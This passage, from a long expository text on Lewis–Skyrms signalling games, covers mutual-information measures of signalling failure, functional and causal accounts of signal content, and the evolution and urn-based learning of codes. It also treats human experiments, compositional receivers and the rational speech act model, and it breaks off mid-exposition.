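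The proof fails if the receiver has another source of information about the state. A watcher who can hear oars on the river may act on that sound as well as on the lanterns, and then some of I(S; A) comes from the sound.

### Four states and three failures

Suppose the British will do one of four things, each equally likely: stay in Boston, leave by land, leave by water, or split up and use both routes. The sexton signals these states by hanging zero, one, two or three lanterns, in that order, and the receivers in Charlestown have one right act for each state. The entropy of the state is 2 bits, and if both sides follow the code, the mutual information between the state and the act is also 2 bits.

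In the first failure, the sexton follows the code, but the watcher treats three lanterns as two and prepares for the water route in both cases. The signals carry all 2 bits. The watcher prepares for water on half the nights, and someone who saw only these preparations would have 1 bit of uncertainty about which of two states had prompted them. On the other nights, his act reveals the state exactly. The average uncertainty is half a bit, so his acts carry 1.5 bits about the state, and he acts correctly three times in four.

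In the second failure, the sexton hangs two lanterns both when the troops go by water and when they split up. The signals now carry only 1.5 bits. A watcher who knows of the habit can do no better than pick one of the two matching acts when he sees two lanterns, and he will be right on half of those nights. As in the first failure, 1.5 bits reach the act and the watcher succeeds three times in four. Both numbers stay the same if he chooses between the two acts by tossing a coin.

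In the third failure, the sexton follows the code perfectly and the watcher responds to each signal with a different act, but always the wrong one. He prepares for land when the steeple is empty, for water when he sees one lantern, for both routes when he sees two, and goes to bed when he sees three.

| | I(S; M) | I(M; A) | I(S; A) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watcher merges two signals | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits | ¾ |
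| Sexton merges two states | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits | ¾ |
| Watcher follows a crossed code | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |

The sender's information loss is the entropy of the state minus I(S; M), and the receiver's is I(S; M) minus I(S; A). When the watcher merges signals, the sender loses nothing and the receiver loses half a bit. When the sexton merges states, these losses are reversed. Neither success nor I(S; A) distinguishes the two failures, so anyone who measured only these might try to correct the wrong agent.

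With the crossed code, both subtractions give zero even though every act is wrong. Comparing the two vectors signal by signal does show the mismatch. Two lanterns carry 2 bits in favour of the state "by water" and 2 bits in favour of the act "prepare for both routes". But recognising this as a mistake requires knowing which act suits which state, which the payoffs specify.

Martínez criticises Skyrms's measures because they use the probabilities of the states and the two agents' rules but not the payoffs. Martínez instead uses rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with imperfect transmission, to find the smallest I(S; A), the information shared between states and acts, that keeps error within a chosen limit. In a game with three equally likely states and one right act for each, agents who exchange no information are wrong two times in three on average, and they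 need about 1.58 bits to be right every time.

In the game with four states, the same method shows that a success rate of three in four requires only about 0.79 bits. A watcher could achieve this by following the code three times in four and otherwise doing one of the three wrong acts at random. The watcher who merges two signals succeeds equally often but transmits nearly twice as much, because his mistakes follow a pattern. He is always right when he goes to bed or prepares for land. The extra information is useful only if somebody can act on it, such as a neighbour who knows to double-check whenever the watcher prepares for water.

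### Functional content

Skyrms thinks that when the sender and receiver have the same interests, we can explain what has gone wrong with the crossed code without bringing back intentions and comparing what the sender meant with what the receiver understood. Information about the state gets through perfectly if the receiver acts just as he would have acted had he seen the state himself. The crossed code fails this test, as it should. But the test applies to the exchange as a whole, and does not give each signal a meaning that could be true on one night and false on another.

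Skyrms does have an account of such meanings. If a signal rules out some of the states, its *propositional content* is that one of the remaining states obtains. Birch shows that on this account no signal can be false, because the sender would have to use it in a state that it rules out, and a signal rules out a state only if the sender never uses it in that state. Vervets occasionally give the leopard call on seeing a cheetah, and most people would call this a mistake. But by Skyrms's definition, the call means that a leopard, a cheetah or anything else that has ever set it off is present.

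In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) propose that signals have *functional content* as well as informational content. A signal's informational content is the same whether the receiver responds with the best act in every state or with the worst. Its functional content depends on why the two agents keep using the signal as they do. A vervet's snake call may be a false alarm most of the time, but monkeys keep giving and heeding it because there is sometimes a snake.

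Under their definition, a signal has functional content only if the sender's and receiver's rules are at an equilibrium that some selection process maintains. The receiver must also respond to the signal differently than to at least one other signal. If both conditions hold, the signal's functional content consists of the states in which the receiver's response benefits both agents and so helps keep their rules in place.

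To measure benefit, Shea and colleagues compare payoffs with a baseline, which is what each agent would get on average if the receiver ignored all signals and always did the single act that served it best. Let v_S and v_R be the baselines of the sender and the receiver, and let u_S(s, a) and u_R(s, a) be their payoffs when the receiver does act a in state s. For signal m, the weight of state s is

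x(s) = P(s | m) · Σ P(a | m) · min[u_S(s, a) − v_S, u_R(s, a) − v_R],

where the sum runs over the acts. The weight is zero unless the response to m gives both agents more than their baselines in that state. Dividing each weight by their total gives a vector that adds up to one. For comparison, Shea and colleagues also write informational content as a vector that adds up to one, by listing the probabilities of the states given the signal.

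One of their cases has three equally likely states, three acts and only two signals. It might describe an animal with three predators, three ways of escaping and two calls. The sender and receiver get the same payoffs:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| State 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| State 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

They do best when the sender uses signal 1 in states 1 and 2 and signal 2 in state 3, and the receiver answers signal 1 with act 1 and signal 2 with act 3. This earns them 7 on average. Without signals, the receiver would do best by always choosing act 3, which earns 4 on average, so 4 is the baseline.

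The informational content of signal 1 is ⟨0.5, 0.5, 0⟩, which means "state 1 or state 2". For functional content, state 1 has a weight of ½ × (7 − 4) = 1.5. State 2 has no weight, because doing act 1 in state 2 earns the baseline of 4. The functional content of signal 1 is therefore ⟨1, 0, 0⟩, or "state 1". Both kinds of content are "state 3" for signal 2.

The definition therefore allows false signals, since the sender uses signal 1 in state 2 as often as in state 1. Nobody is cheating, because the two agents want the same thing and just have too few signals. Shea and colleagues present a later case, about mating displays, as their first in which a signal is sometimes false, but by their own definition signal 1 already qualifies here. It also seems odd to say that state 2 plays no part in keeping signal 1 in use, because a sender who switched to signal 2 in state 2 would get 0 instead of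 4. The result depends on the choice of baseline, and a small change in the payoffs alters it. If act 1 earned 5 in state 2, the baseline would still be 4, and the functional content would become ⟨0.75, 0.25, 0⟩. Although the vector changes gradually with the payoffs, its summary in words would change abruptly to "state 1 or state 2".

Shea and colleagues admit several limits. In some games with costly signals, the agents reach an equilibrium in which signals match the states perfectly but both sides are worse off than if nobody signalled. No state then beats the baseline, so the signals have no functional content, however well they coordinate behaviour. A baseline drawn from nearby patterns of behaviour might solve this, but Shea and colleagues leave the question open. They also describe a problem that arises when interests differ. In one game, the sender uses the same signal for two states,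 and the receiver's response benefits only the sender in one state and only the receiver in the other. There is no state in which both benefit, so the combined vector is undefined, although each agent has a good reason to keep to its rule. Shea and colleagues suggest recording a separate vector for each agent, and have no settled view on whether a combined one is possible.

The restriction to equilibria also excludes agents that are still learning. The watcher who treats three lanterns as two is right three times in four, but he could do better by changing his habit, so the system is not at equilibrium and its signals have no functional content. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, interpret the account more broadly, as able to assign content to signals even far from equilibrium. The formula allows this, although the stated definition requires an equilibrium.

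Skyrms and Barrett accept that a signal's content and information can differ, and offer another way to find the content. They look only at contexts where sender and receiver have a common interest, and read the meaning from how the agents use the signal there. The word "wolf" gets its meaning from villagers who warn one another, not from the boy who shouts it for fun, even if he shouts it more often than they do. Birch's own solution is to find the signalling system nearest to the agents' actual behaviour and treat the information the signal would carry in that system as its content.

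These proposals often agree, but they differ on a case that Skyrms and Barrett discuss. There are three equally likely states, each with one right act. The sender sends signal 1 in states 1 and 2. In state 3 it sends signal 3 in 99 per cent of cases and signal 2 in the rest. The receiver answers signal 1 with act 1 in 99 per cent of cases and with act 2 in the rest, and always answers signals 2 and 3 with act 3.

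| | Signal 1 means | Signal 2 means |
|---|---|---|
| Skyrms and Barrett | state 1 or state 2 | state 3 |
| Shea and colleagues | state 1 | state 3 |
| Birch | state 1 | state 2 |

Skyrms and Barrett object to Birch's answer for signal 2 because the sender never uses that signal in state 2. They expected their own answers to match those of Shea and colleagues, but for signal 1 they match only if the receiver divides its responses more evenly, doing each of the two acts more than a third of the time. Skyrms and Barrett doubt that there has to be a single account that is right in every detail. All three agree about signalling systems, where informational and functional content coincide.

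### Carrying information without affecting the act

So far a signal has counted as informative about an act if the two vary together. *Signals that make a Difference* (Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville, 2020) argues that this shows what information a signal *carries*, but not what information *flows* from it to the act. Skyrms writes about both, but according to the paper his measure captures only the first.

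Their simplest example is an organism whose internal sender puts the same signal into two channels, only one of which leads to the receiver. Suppose the sexton always puts as many lamps in a locked cellar as he hangs in the steeple. The cellar lamps then carry exactly as much information as the steeple lanterns about the state and about what people in Charlestown do. Conditional measures don't distinguish the two either, because someone who knows how many lamps are in one place learns nothing more from the other.

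A British spy who broke into the cellar could use the information there to predict what the rebels would do, but that information does not explain why they did it. Calcott and colleagues propose treating a network of signals as a network of causes and asking what would happen if someone changed a signal. Removing a lantern from the steeple would change what happened in Charlestown, while removing a lamp from the cellar would have no effect.

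Their measure, *average control*, makes this into a calculation. An experimenter fixes the state of the world and then sets the signal by hand, choosing each value as often as it normally occurs but without regard to the state. The mutual information between these settings and the receiver's acts shows how much control the signal has in that state. Repeating this for every state and averaging by the states' probabilities gives

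Σ P(s) Σ P(m) Σ P(a | do(s), do(m)) log₂ [P(a | do(s), do(m)) / P(a | do(s))],

where the sums run over states, signals and acts. The notation "do", from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks a value that the experimenter has set and not merely observed. In the organism with two channels, Calcott and colleagues suppose that the world is in its "on" state 20 per cent of the time. Both channels then carry about 0.72 bits about the act. Average control is also 0.72 bits for the connected channel, but zero for the copy.

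The difference can arise even when every channel affects what the receiver does. Suppose that the two routes are equally likely, and that the steeple has matching lanterns on its east and west sides. Charlestown follows the east side in fog and the west side in clear weather. Each side carries 1 bit of information about the acts, however common fog is. But if 99 nights in 100 are foggy, average control is 0.99 bits for the east side and 0.01 bits for the west. Calcott and colleagues build an abstract network of this kind, and mention slime mould cells, which seem to use different internal pathways to follow a chemical trail depending on how steep its gradient is.

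Average control measures how much influence a channel has while the others are working, which can differ from how much the organism would lose without it when channels duplicate each other. In another of their networks, the receiver acts if either of two channels is on, and normally both are on or both are off. Switching on either channel when both are off triggers the act, but switching one off when both are on changes nothing, because the other is still on. If the two states are equally likely, each channel has 0.5 bits of average control, yet the organism could lose one of them without any effect on its behaviour.

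If there is only one channel from sender to receiver, average control equals the mutual information between signal and act, so the figures for the four-state lantern code do not change. In the crossed code, the lanterns still have 2 bits of control over the acts even though every act is wrong, so a causal measure can show that the receiver is responding to the signal but not that it is responding well.

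The argument also shows that a signal only has to vary with the state to represent it, but has to affect the receiver's behaviour to explain that behaviour. Calcott and colleagues think this matters for Skyrms's claim that evolution can create information. Selection may produce a lot of information in idle copies like the cellar lamps, but only because some other signal affects what the organism does, and so how well it survives.

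Even if a channel that no receiver responds to contains no signals, Calcott and colleagues argue that it is still worth modelling, because later evolution may connect it to a receiver. Artiga, in *Signals Are Minimal Causes*, adopts the causal approach but is stricter, counting something as a signal only if it caused the receiver's behaviour in the conditions under which the system evolved. Artiga also requires a signal to be a minimal cause, one that sets off the response without supplying what the response needs. This excludes pollen, which causes changes in the plant that receives it, though nobody calls pollination communication. Airborne chemicals from a damaged tomato plant do qualify, because they lead its neighbours to switch on their own defences.

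## The maximal signalling system and how learners fall short of it

A measured loss of information means more when compared with a best case, which Pilarski and colleagues call a *maximal signalling system*. Here the sender transmits "the most informative information regarding the sender's intent", and the receiver gets as much as possible out of the signal, which Pilarski and colleagues take to mean understanding the intent and acting accordingly.

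In the basic form of Lewis's game, where each state has exactly one right act, the definition reduces to two requirements. The sender must use a different signal in each state, and the receiver must respond to each signal with the right act for the state in which it is sent. The crossed lantern code meets only the first requirement, because every signal identified its state but every response was wrong. The pairs of rules that meet both requirements are Lewis's signalling systems.

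With n states, n signals and n acts, there are n! maximal signalling systems ("n factorial", or n × (n − 1) × … × 1). The sender can pick any of the n signals for the first state, any of the remaining n − 1 for the second, and so on, and only one receiver's rule fits the sender's choices. That makes 2 systems for two states, 6 for three, 24 for four and 40,320 for eight. All of them are equally good if signals carry no penalty, but they are rare among the possible pairs of rules. Each agent has nⁿ possible rules, so there are 729 pairs for three states and about 281 trillion for eight.

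### When there are fewer signals than states

A receiver who goes only by the signal cannot do more different acts than there are signals. With k signals and n equally likely states, the best possible payoff is therefore k/n, for example ⅔ with two signals and three states. "Maximal" can mean either the best payoff or the most information, and a code can achieve the first without the second. Suppose there are four equally likely states and two signals. A sender who uses each signal for two states conveys 1 bit, and one who uses the first signal for three states and the second for the fourth conveys about 0.81 bits. The receiver is right half the time with either code, so both are maximal in payoff, but only the first is maximal in information.

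Agents can also earn the best payoff without full information when several states call for the same act. Skyrms describes a game with four states in which the receiver faces one of two decisions. In the first decision, states 1 and 2 call for one act and states 3 and 4 for another. In the second, states 1 and 3 call for one act and states 2 and 4 for another. If the states are equally likely, identifying the state takes 2 bits, but 1 bit is enough to get either decision right every time. Each decision depends on a different bit, so the receiver first has to signal which decision it faces. The sender then finds out what matters for that decision and signals back.

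Pilarski and colleagues' definition can allow for this because they compare the signal with what the sender intends to convey, not with everything the sender could know. A sender who intends only to answer the receiver's question can do so fully with one of two signals.

### Evolutionary stability

Biologists call a state of a population *evolutionarily stable* if any small group of mutants with different rules does worse than the rest and dies out. Signalling systems are evolutionarily stable because they are strict equilibria, in which any agent that changes its rule alone does worse. Skyrms points out that nothing else in the basic game is evolutionarily stable. For example, in one of Skyrms's partial pooling equilibria, the sender uses signal 3 in state 1 and signal 1 in states 2 and 3, and never uses signal 2. The receiver does act 1 on seeing signal 3, and act 3 on seeing anything else.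 A mutant sender that used signal 2 in states 2 and 3 would get the same responses as the other senders, so selection would not remove it.

It is tempting to conclude that evolution must nearly always arrive at a signalling system. To see whether it does, theorists need a model of how populations change, and the simplest is the *replicator dynamics*. If xᵢ is the share of the population that follows rule i, Wᵢ is the average payoff of that rule and W is the average payoff of the whole population, then

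dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (Wᵢ − W).

Rules with above-average payoffs become more common, and those with below-average payoffs become rarer. The equation can describe reproduction or people imitating whoever is doing well.

When two states are equally likely, nearly every starting population ends up at a signalling system. Suppose that in a population of lantern-hangers and watchers, the hangers ignore the troops, the watchers ignore the lanterns, and the watchers are right half the time. A few newcomers who all follow the same code will also be right half the time when they meet the others, but always right when they meet one another, so they spread.

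This stops working if the British go by water nine times in ten. The established watchers always prepare for water, so they are right 90 per cent of the time. If half the established senders always hang one lantern and half always hang two, a newcomer who acts on their lanterns will be right only half the time. Skyrms explains in the chapter *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* that such newcomers do too badly with the established population to spread, and that populations become more likely to end up pooling as the probabilities become more unequal.

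With three states, some populations fail to reach the maximal signalling system even if the states are equally likely. *David Lewis in the Lab* (Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues, 2014) cites a simulation of the replicator dynamics in which 4.7 per cent of starting points led to partial pooling. These equilibria are *neutrally stable*, meaning that a population near one stays near it without being pulled all the way to it. Mutants that could move away from the equilibrium do as well as the rest of the population but no better, so selection does not move the population elsewhere.

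Selection can even hold pooling firmly in place if signalling reduces payoffs. In another of Skyrms's examples, a right act is worth 1, and the less likely of two states has a probability of one third. Sending the signal available for that state reduces the sender's payoff by 0.3, and attending to signals reduces the receiver's by 0.1. Suppose the sender always uses the other signal, which carries no penalty, and the receiver always does the act for the likelier state. Neither can gain by changing alone, because the receiver would ignore the sender's new signal, and a receiver who started attending would get the same signal every time. Pooling is then also evolutionarily stable, so the claim that only signalling systems are stable depends on sending and attending to signals carrying no penalty.

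### Learning with urns

Two individuals can also arrive at a code by trial and error, without a larger population. The standard model uses urns and balls, and Barrett (2006) simulated it many thousands of times in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*. The sender has an urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball for each signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, and each urn starts with one ball for each act. Each play has four steps.

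1. Chance picks a state.
2. The sender draws a ball at random from the urn for that state and sends the signal written on it.
3. The receiver draws a ball at random from the urn for that signal and does the act written on it.
4. If the act is right, both agents put their balls back and add another of the same kind. If it is wrong, they just put them back.

The probability of a signal is its share of the balls in the urn. In the two-state game, each signal starts at ½. After one success, the signal that worked has two balls out of three, so its probability in that state is ⅔, and after another it is ¾. The receiver's urns change in the same way. The first few successes are luck, but they make the agents more likely to use one code, and so more likely to succeed with it again. When an urn holds thousands of balls, one more hardly changes the probabilities, so the agents learn quickly at first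 and then ever more slowly.

With two equally likely states, urn learners always seem to reach a signalling system. Barrett ran the game 1,000 times for a million plays each, and only three runs ended with a success rate below 80 per cent. Those three reached a signalling system later. *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* (Barrett and Zollman, 2008) cites a proof that urn learners in this game converge to a signalling system.

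### A partial pooling equilibrium with three states

With three states, about one run in ten fails. In one failed run that Barrett reports, each urn ended with between about 127,000 and 333,000 balls, and the agents behaved as follows.

| State | Signal | Act |
|---|---|---|
| A | signal 0 (56%) or signal 2 (44%) | always A |
| B | signal 1 | B (62%) or C (38%) |
| C | signal 1 | B (62%) or C (38%) |

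Rare exceptions aside, the agents use two signals for state A and only one for B and C together. They are always right in state A and, on average, right half the time in the other two, so their success rate is about ⅔. The signals carry about 0.92 of a possible 1.58 bits about the state. The acts carry the same amount, so all of the loss occurs on the sender's side, although the sender has enough signals to distinguish all three states.

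The pair would do better if the sender kept signal 0 for state A and used signal 2 for state C, but neither agent gains by changing alone. If only the sender changes, the receiver will still respond to signal 2 with act A, and the pair will fail every time in state C. Barrett and Zollman work through a similar case in which the receiver divides its responses to the shared signal evenly, and the sender's change lowers the payoff from ⅔ to ½. If the receiver instead starts answering signal 2 with act C, it will be wrong, because the sender still uses that signal only in state A.

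Both agents could try the new use at the same time by chance, but this is extremely unlikely. By the end of Barrett's run, the sender's urn for state C held 126,808 balls, one of which was for signal 2. The receiver's urn for signal 2 held 146,831 balls, one of which was for act C. The agents would draw these two balls together about once in every 19 billion occurrences of state C, and the success would add only one ball to each urn.

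### How often learners fail

Barrett ran the game 1,000 times for each number of states, with a million plays per run. The table lists the failure rates alongside the number of signalling systems and the number of possible pairs of rules.

| States, signals and acts | Signalling systems | Pairs of rules | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 729 | 0.096 |
| 4 | 24 | 65,536 | 0.219 |
| 8 | 40,320 | about 281 trillion | 0.594 |

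The breakdown of the eight-state runs shows that the failure rate of 0.594 is the share of runs with a success rate below 0.875, although Barrett says that a run failed if its success rate was below 0.8. The higher limit is more sensible for eight states, because agents who merge just two of them can still be right seven times in eight. More practice doesn't seem to help much. With four states, 32 per cent of runs were failing after 10,000 plays and 22 per cent after a million. In a smaller batch of 100 runs, 19 per cent were still failing after 100 million.

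Every run did better than chance, even those that failed, and the four-state runs that failed approached a success rate of ¾, never ½. Having more signals than states made failure much rarer, though some signals were then redundant. In batches of 200 runs with three states, 12 per cent failed with three signals, 1.5 per cent with four and none with five. When there were fewer signals than states, learners nearly always approached the best possible success rate. All 200 runs with three states and two signals did so, approaching ⅔.

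Unequal probabilities did much more damage. Barrett ran the three-state game 100 times with each of these sets of probabilities:

| Probabilities of the three states | Runs that approached perfect signalling |
|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 92% |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 69% |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 42% |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 12% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0% |

Barrett and Zollman suggest that this happens because the agents can do well enough by acting as if the common state always holds, which reinforces the use of several signals for that state. They lose no balls when they fail in the rare states, so nothing undoes the habit. In the most unequal game, 37 of the 100 runs ended with a success rate of 80 per cent, which is what a receiver gets by always doing the act for the common state. Such a receiver uses no information, yet it scores higher than the partial poolers above, who acted on 0.92 bits but were right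 only two times in three.

### People playing the game

Human players learn much faster than urn models do, and they seem to learn differently. In the experiment by Bruner and colleagues, students at the University of California, Irvine, played in groups of six senders and six receivers. In each round, a computer formed new pairs and showed each sender a symbol. The sender chose a meaningless signal, and the receiver tried to pick the symbol the sender had seen. The instructions did not describe the task as communication. Groups quickly developed codes in the simplest game, and were less likely to do so with three states or when one state was more probable than the other, as the theory predicts.

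Cochran and Barrett (2020), in *How signaling conventions are established*, used a similar design but varied the number of signals. Most groups had 60 rounds to find a code.

| States | Signals | Sessions that reached or came near the best code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 of 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 of 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 of 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 of 12 |

The successful groups in the two-state games learned about a hundred times faster than simulated urn learners. These groups were seldom perfect, because a few players forgot the code, experimented or refused to give way. In one failed session, several senders stuck to opposite codes throughout, and the group was right only 53 per cent of the time.

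Extra signals slowed people down, mainly by making the receivers' task harder. Each sender usually settled on one signal per state, but different senders chose different signals, so a receiver had to learn all of them. Some receivers interpreted a rare signal correctly but misinterpreted it when it came up again several rounds later.

In the game with two states and two signals, Cochran and Barrett's players repeated their first successful choice at the next opportunity about 90 per cent of the time, whereas an urn learner does so with probability ⅔. The players also gave up a choice that had worked for a while if it then failed a few times in a row. Cochran and Barrett conclude that people follow a rule called *win-stay/lose-shift with inertia*, keeping a choice while it works and changing it after several consecutive failures.

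This would help explain why people did so badly with three states and two signals, a game in which the urn learners always approached the best possible success rate. Even the best code fails one time in three in this game, so players who change after failures will tend to break up a good code. One player reported in a survey that the other group "did not affect my symbols". But the evidence for this explanation is thin, and three states are harder anyway. Some of Bruner and colleagues' groups failed to find a perfect code for three states even with three signals.

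### Ways out of partial pooling

Urn learners get stuck partly because they never remove a ball. Barrett had both agents remove a ball of the kind they had drawn whenever they failed, as long as at least one of each kind remained. With four states, this raised the share of successful runs from 78 to 99 per cent. Removing two balls for each failure lowered it to 76 per cent. With eight states, the best scheme Barrett tried added two balls for a success and removed one for a failure, which raised the share of runs above the 0.875 mark from 41 to 89 per cent. Adding one and removing one cut it to less than 19 per cent. Beginners with eight states are wrong seven times in eight, so such heavy punishment cancels their few successes before they can learn from them.

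Random changes to the urns also help. Barrett multiplied the number of balls of each kind by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 after every play, and all the runs with three, four and eight states then approached perfect signalling. This mutation works because the changes get larger as the urns fill. Barrett found that adding random errors to the sender's signals did not help, presumably because the urns stayed as lopsided as before.

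Barrett and Zollman think these results have a common cause, which is that agents do better if they can forget. They tested this with a model that psychologists had fitted to human learning, in which each choice loses a fixed fraction of its accumulated weight whenever it comes up for revision. The three states had probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. When agents forgot 0.1 per cent at a time, 36 per cent of runs ended with a success rate below 93 per cent. When they forgot 1 per cent, none did, and the average success rate was 98.6 per cent. When they forgot 30 per cent, the average fell to 93.7 per cent. Agents that forget faster escape bad codes more easily, but they also have more trouble keeping a good one.

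The most forgetful rule Barrett and Zollman studied is *win-stay/lose-randomize*. Agents keep a choice that has just worked and replace one that has just failed with a random choice, which may be the same one again. Barrett and Zollman prove that two such agents will reach a signalling system with probability 1, for any number of states and any state probabilities above zero, because they can still get to one from any point in the game.

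Suppose the sender uses one signal for two states. The receiver's response to it must be wrong in at least one of them, and another signal must be going unused. When the pair next fails in that state, the sender may happen to switch to the unused signal while the receiver happens to change nothing. A series of such accidents gives every state its own signal. The receiver can then correct its wrong responses one at a time, as each fails. Only a signalling system never fails, so the agents stop changing only when they reach one. Since some series of accidents can always take them to a signalling system, they will reach one in the long run.

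However, a single misread signal can make two agents of this kind abandon a perfect code. The inertia that Cochran and Barrett found in people protects against this. *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* (2021) proves that two agents who follow the human rule also reach a signalling system with probability 1, except in the two-state game when both change after every failure. In that case they can keep changing at the same time and never settle on a shared code. Inertia can also speed up learning, since it preserves the parts of a code that already work while the agents repair the rest.

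Shearer (2025), in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, keeps the slow accumulation of balls but rearranges the urns. An ordinary sender consults only the urn for the current state, so nothing stops the urns for two states from filling up with balls for the same signal. Shearer's sender has an urn for each *signal*, filled with balls for states. It goes through the signals in a fixed order, draws a ball from each urn, and uses the first signal whose ball matches the state it has observed. If xᵢⱼ is the share of balls for state i in the urn for signal j, the probability of using signal 2 in state i is

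xᵢ₂ (1 − xᵢ₁),

because the sender must first pass over signal 1. Once the urn for signal 1 is full of balls for state A, it will hardly ever match state B, and the sender will move on to a signal that is still free. The receiver goes through its acts in the same way.

Shearer proves that these agents reach a signalling system with probability 1, however unequal the states' probabilities. In a simulation with five states, with probabilities from about 1 to 32 per cent, 99.1 per cent of runs had more than a 99.9 per cent chance of success after ten million plays. The agents sometimes find no match and do nothing, which Shearer admits is not strictly allowed in Lewis's game. This is a minor departure in theory, but ten million plays is far more than the 60 rounds that most human groups needed.

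### Perfect payoffs without understanding

All these results measure a code's success by how often the receiver is right. Pilarski and colleagues' definition also requires the receiver to understand what the sender intends, and a receiver can be right every time without understanding the parts of a message.

One signalling game has two senders and one receiver. There are four equally likely states, but each sender has only two signals, so the receiver has to combine a signal from each. Barrett found that urn learners solve this game nearly as often as the ordinary four-state game, failing in 27 per cent of runs compared with 22 per cent in the ordinary game. When they succeed, their code looks like a simple grammar. In Freeborn's version, the states are a professor's outfits: a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. One sender says "dress" or "suit", the other says "red" or "blue",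 and the receiver always picks the right outfit.

The philosopher Travis LaCroix proposed a test of whether such a receiver understands the words separately. Suppose the second sender forgets the word "red" and says "rouge" instead, and the receiver knows no French. Someone who understood "dress" would still gather from "dress, rouge" that the professor was wearing a dress, but the standard receiver gathers nothing. The table shows how many bits of information about the outfit each kind of receiver gets from each message.

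| Message after the change | Before the change | Standard receiver | Receiver that understands the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dress, rouge | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| suit, rouge | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| dress, blue | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| suit, blue | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

The standard receiver therefore loses one bit on average, while a receiver that understood the parts would lose half a bit. If both guess when they have to, the standard receiver will be right 62.5 per cent of the time and the one that understood the parts 75 per cent. Before the change, both were right every time, so no record of their successes could have distinguished them. The loss is entirely on the receiver's side, because the signals still carry as much information about the professor's clothes as before.

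The reason is that the standard receiver treats the four messages as if they were four unrelated words. It has one urn for each *pair* of words and none for "dress" alone. When it hears "red" and "dress", it draws from the "red dress" urn. "Dress, rouge" is a new pair, so the receiver starts again with an urn in which every act is equally likely, and all its experience with "dress" is in other urns.

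LaCroix concluded that it may be a mistake to look for the origins of composed meaning only in the form of signals. Freeborn agrees that the standard receiver does not understand the parts of a signal, but attributes this to how the receiver learns and proposes two other ways for it to learn.

The *minimalist* receiver has an urn for each word. When it gets "red dress" right, it adds a ball for that outfit to both the "red" urn and the "dress" urn. On hearing two words, it combines the contents of their urns. This creates a problem, because the "red" urn also contains balls for the red suit, and the "dress" urn contains balls for the blue dress. About half the combined balls are for the right outfit and a quarter for each of these two, so a receiver that drew at random would be wrong half the time. Freeborn's receiver exaggerates the differences instead, choosing act a with probability

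exp(x(a)/T) / Σ exp(x(b)/T),

where x(a) is the combined weight of act a, the sum runs over all the acts b, and T is a constant that sets how strongly the receiver favours the leading act. If the right outfit has a weight of 1,000, the two near misses 500 each, and T is 100, the receiver will choose correctly almost 99 per cent of the time. When "rouge" replaces "red", the "dress" urn is unaffected, and in Freeborn's simulation the receiver loses only about half a bit.

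The *generalist* receiver keeps count of single words, pairs of words, and which acts have succeeded with each. It chooses its act by the whole message, as the standard receiver does, and so reaches a signalling system just as often. If it treats every message containing a new word, such as "rouge", as entirely new, it loses a full bit, even though it has a complete record of how people use "dress". If it assumes that the new word has no bearing on what it already knows about "dress", it loses half a bit. The receiver therefore needs both information about the parts and a rule for falling back on it. However, the old balls that preserve the meaning of "dress" under this rule also make the receiver slower to learn "rouge".

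Freeborn rejects the objection that these receivers have the solution built in, arguing that they are more general learners than the standard one, which has to treat each pair as a unit, and that they could learn other ways of combining words too. Freeborn concedes that their final choice still depends on the whole message, which seems unavoidable because neither word picks out the outfit alone. The test depends on whether the receiver can still use one word when the other fails.

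Freeborn also cites experiments in which people readily work out the meaning of new combinations from parts they have met before. A person might not even lose the half bit. If they knew that the second word was always a colour, and that the only other colour was blue, they could guess what "rouge" meant the first time they heard it.

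## Choosing signals with the receiver's reading in mind

Urn learners improve their signals only by trying them and seeing whether the receiver responds correctly. A sender who can predict how the receiver will read each signal can choose a good one the first time. Grice's speakers make such predictions when they rely on an audience to recognise what they intend. Newton's tappers also tried to predict how they would be understood, but mostly failed. Since about 2012, psychologists and roboticists have modelled such predictions mathematically, for both words and movements.

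### The rational speech act model

The psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the *rational speech act* model in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012). It describes *reference games*, in which a speaker and a listener see the same few objects and the speaker tries to get the listener to pick one of them. The state is the object the speaker has in mind, the signal is a word and the act is the listener's choice. Unlike Lewis's signals, the words already have literal meanings that both players know.

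*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) works through one such game, which has a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". Taken literally, "blue" fits two of the objects equally well. But a speaker who meant the blue circle could have said "circle", which is a reason to think "blue" means the blue square. The model reproduces this reasoning with two listeners and a speaker.

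The *literal listener* goes by the meaning of the word and nothing else. In the notation of *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020), slightly adapted,

L₀(s | m) ∝ l(s, m) P(s),

where l(s, m) is 1 if word m is true of object s and 0 if not, and P(s) is the probability of the object before anyone speaks. The sign ∝ means that we rescale the values so that they add up to one.

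The *pragmatic speaker* prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the right object:

S₁(m | s) ∝ exp(α [log L₀(s | m) − c(m)]).

Here c(m) is the cost of the word, such as the effort of saying it. *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* (2024) describes this speaker as minimising the literal listener's surprise at the object the speaker has in mind. The constant α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best word. *Colors in Context* (2017) explains that a speaker with a small α often chooses poor words.

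Finally, the *pragmatic listener* works backwards from that speaker by Bayes' rule:

L₁(s | m) ∝ S₁(m | s) P(s).

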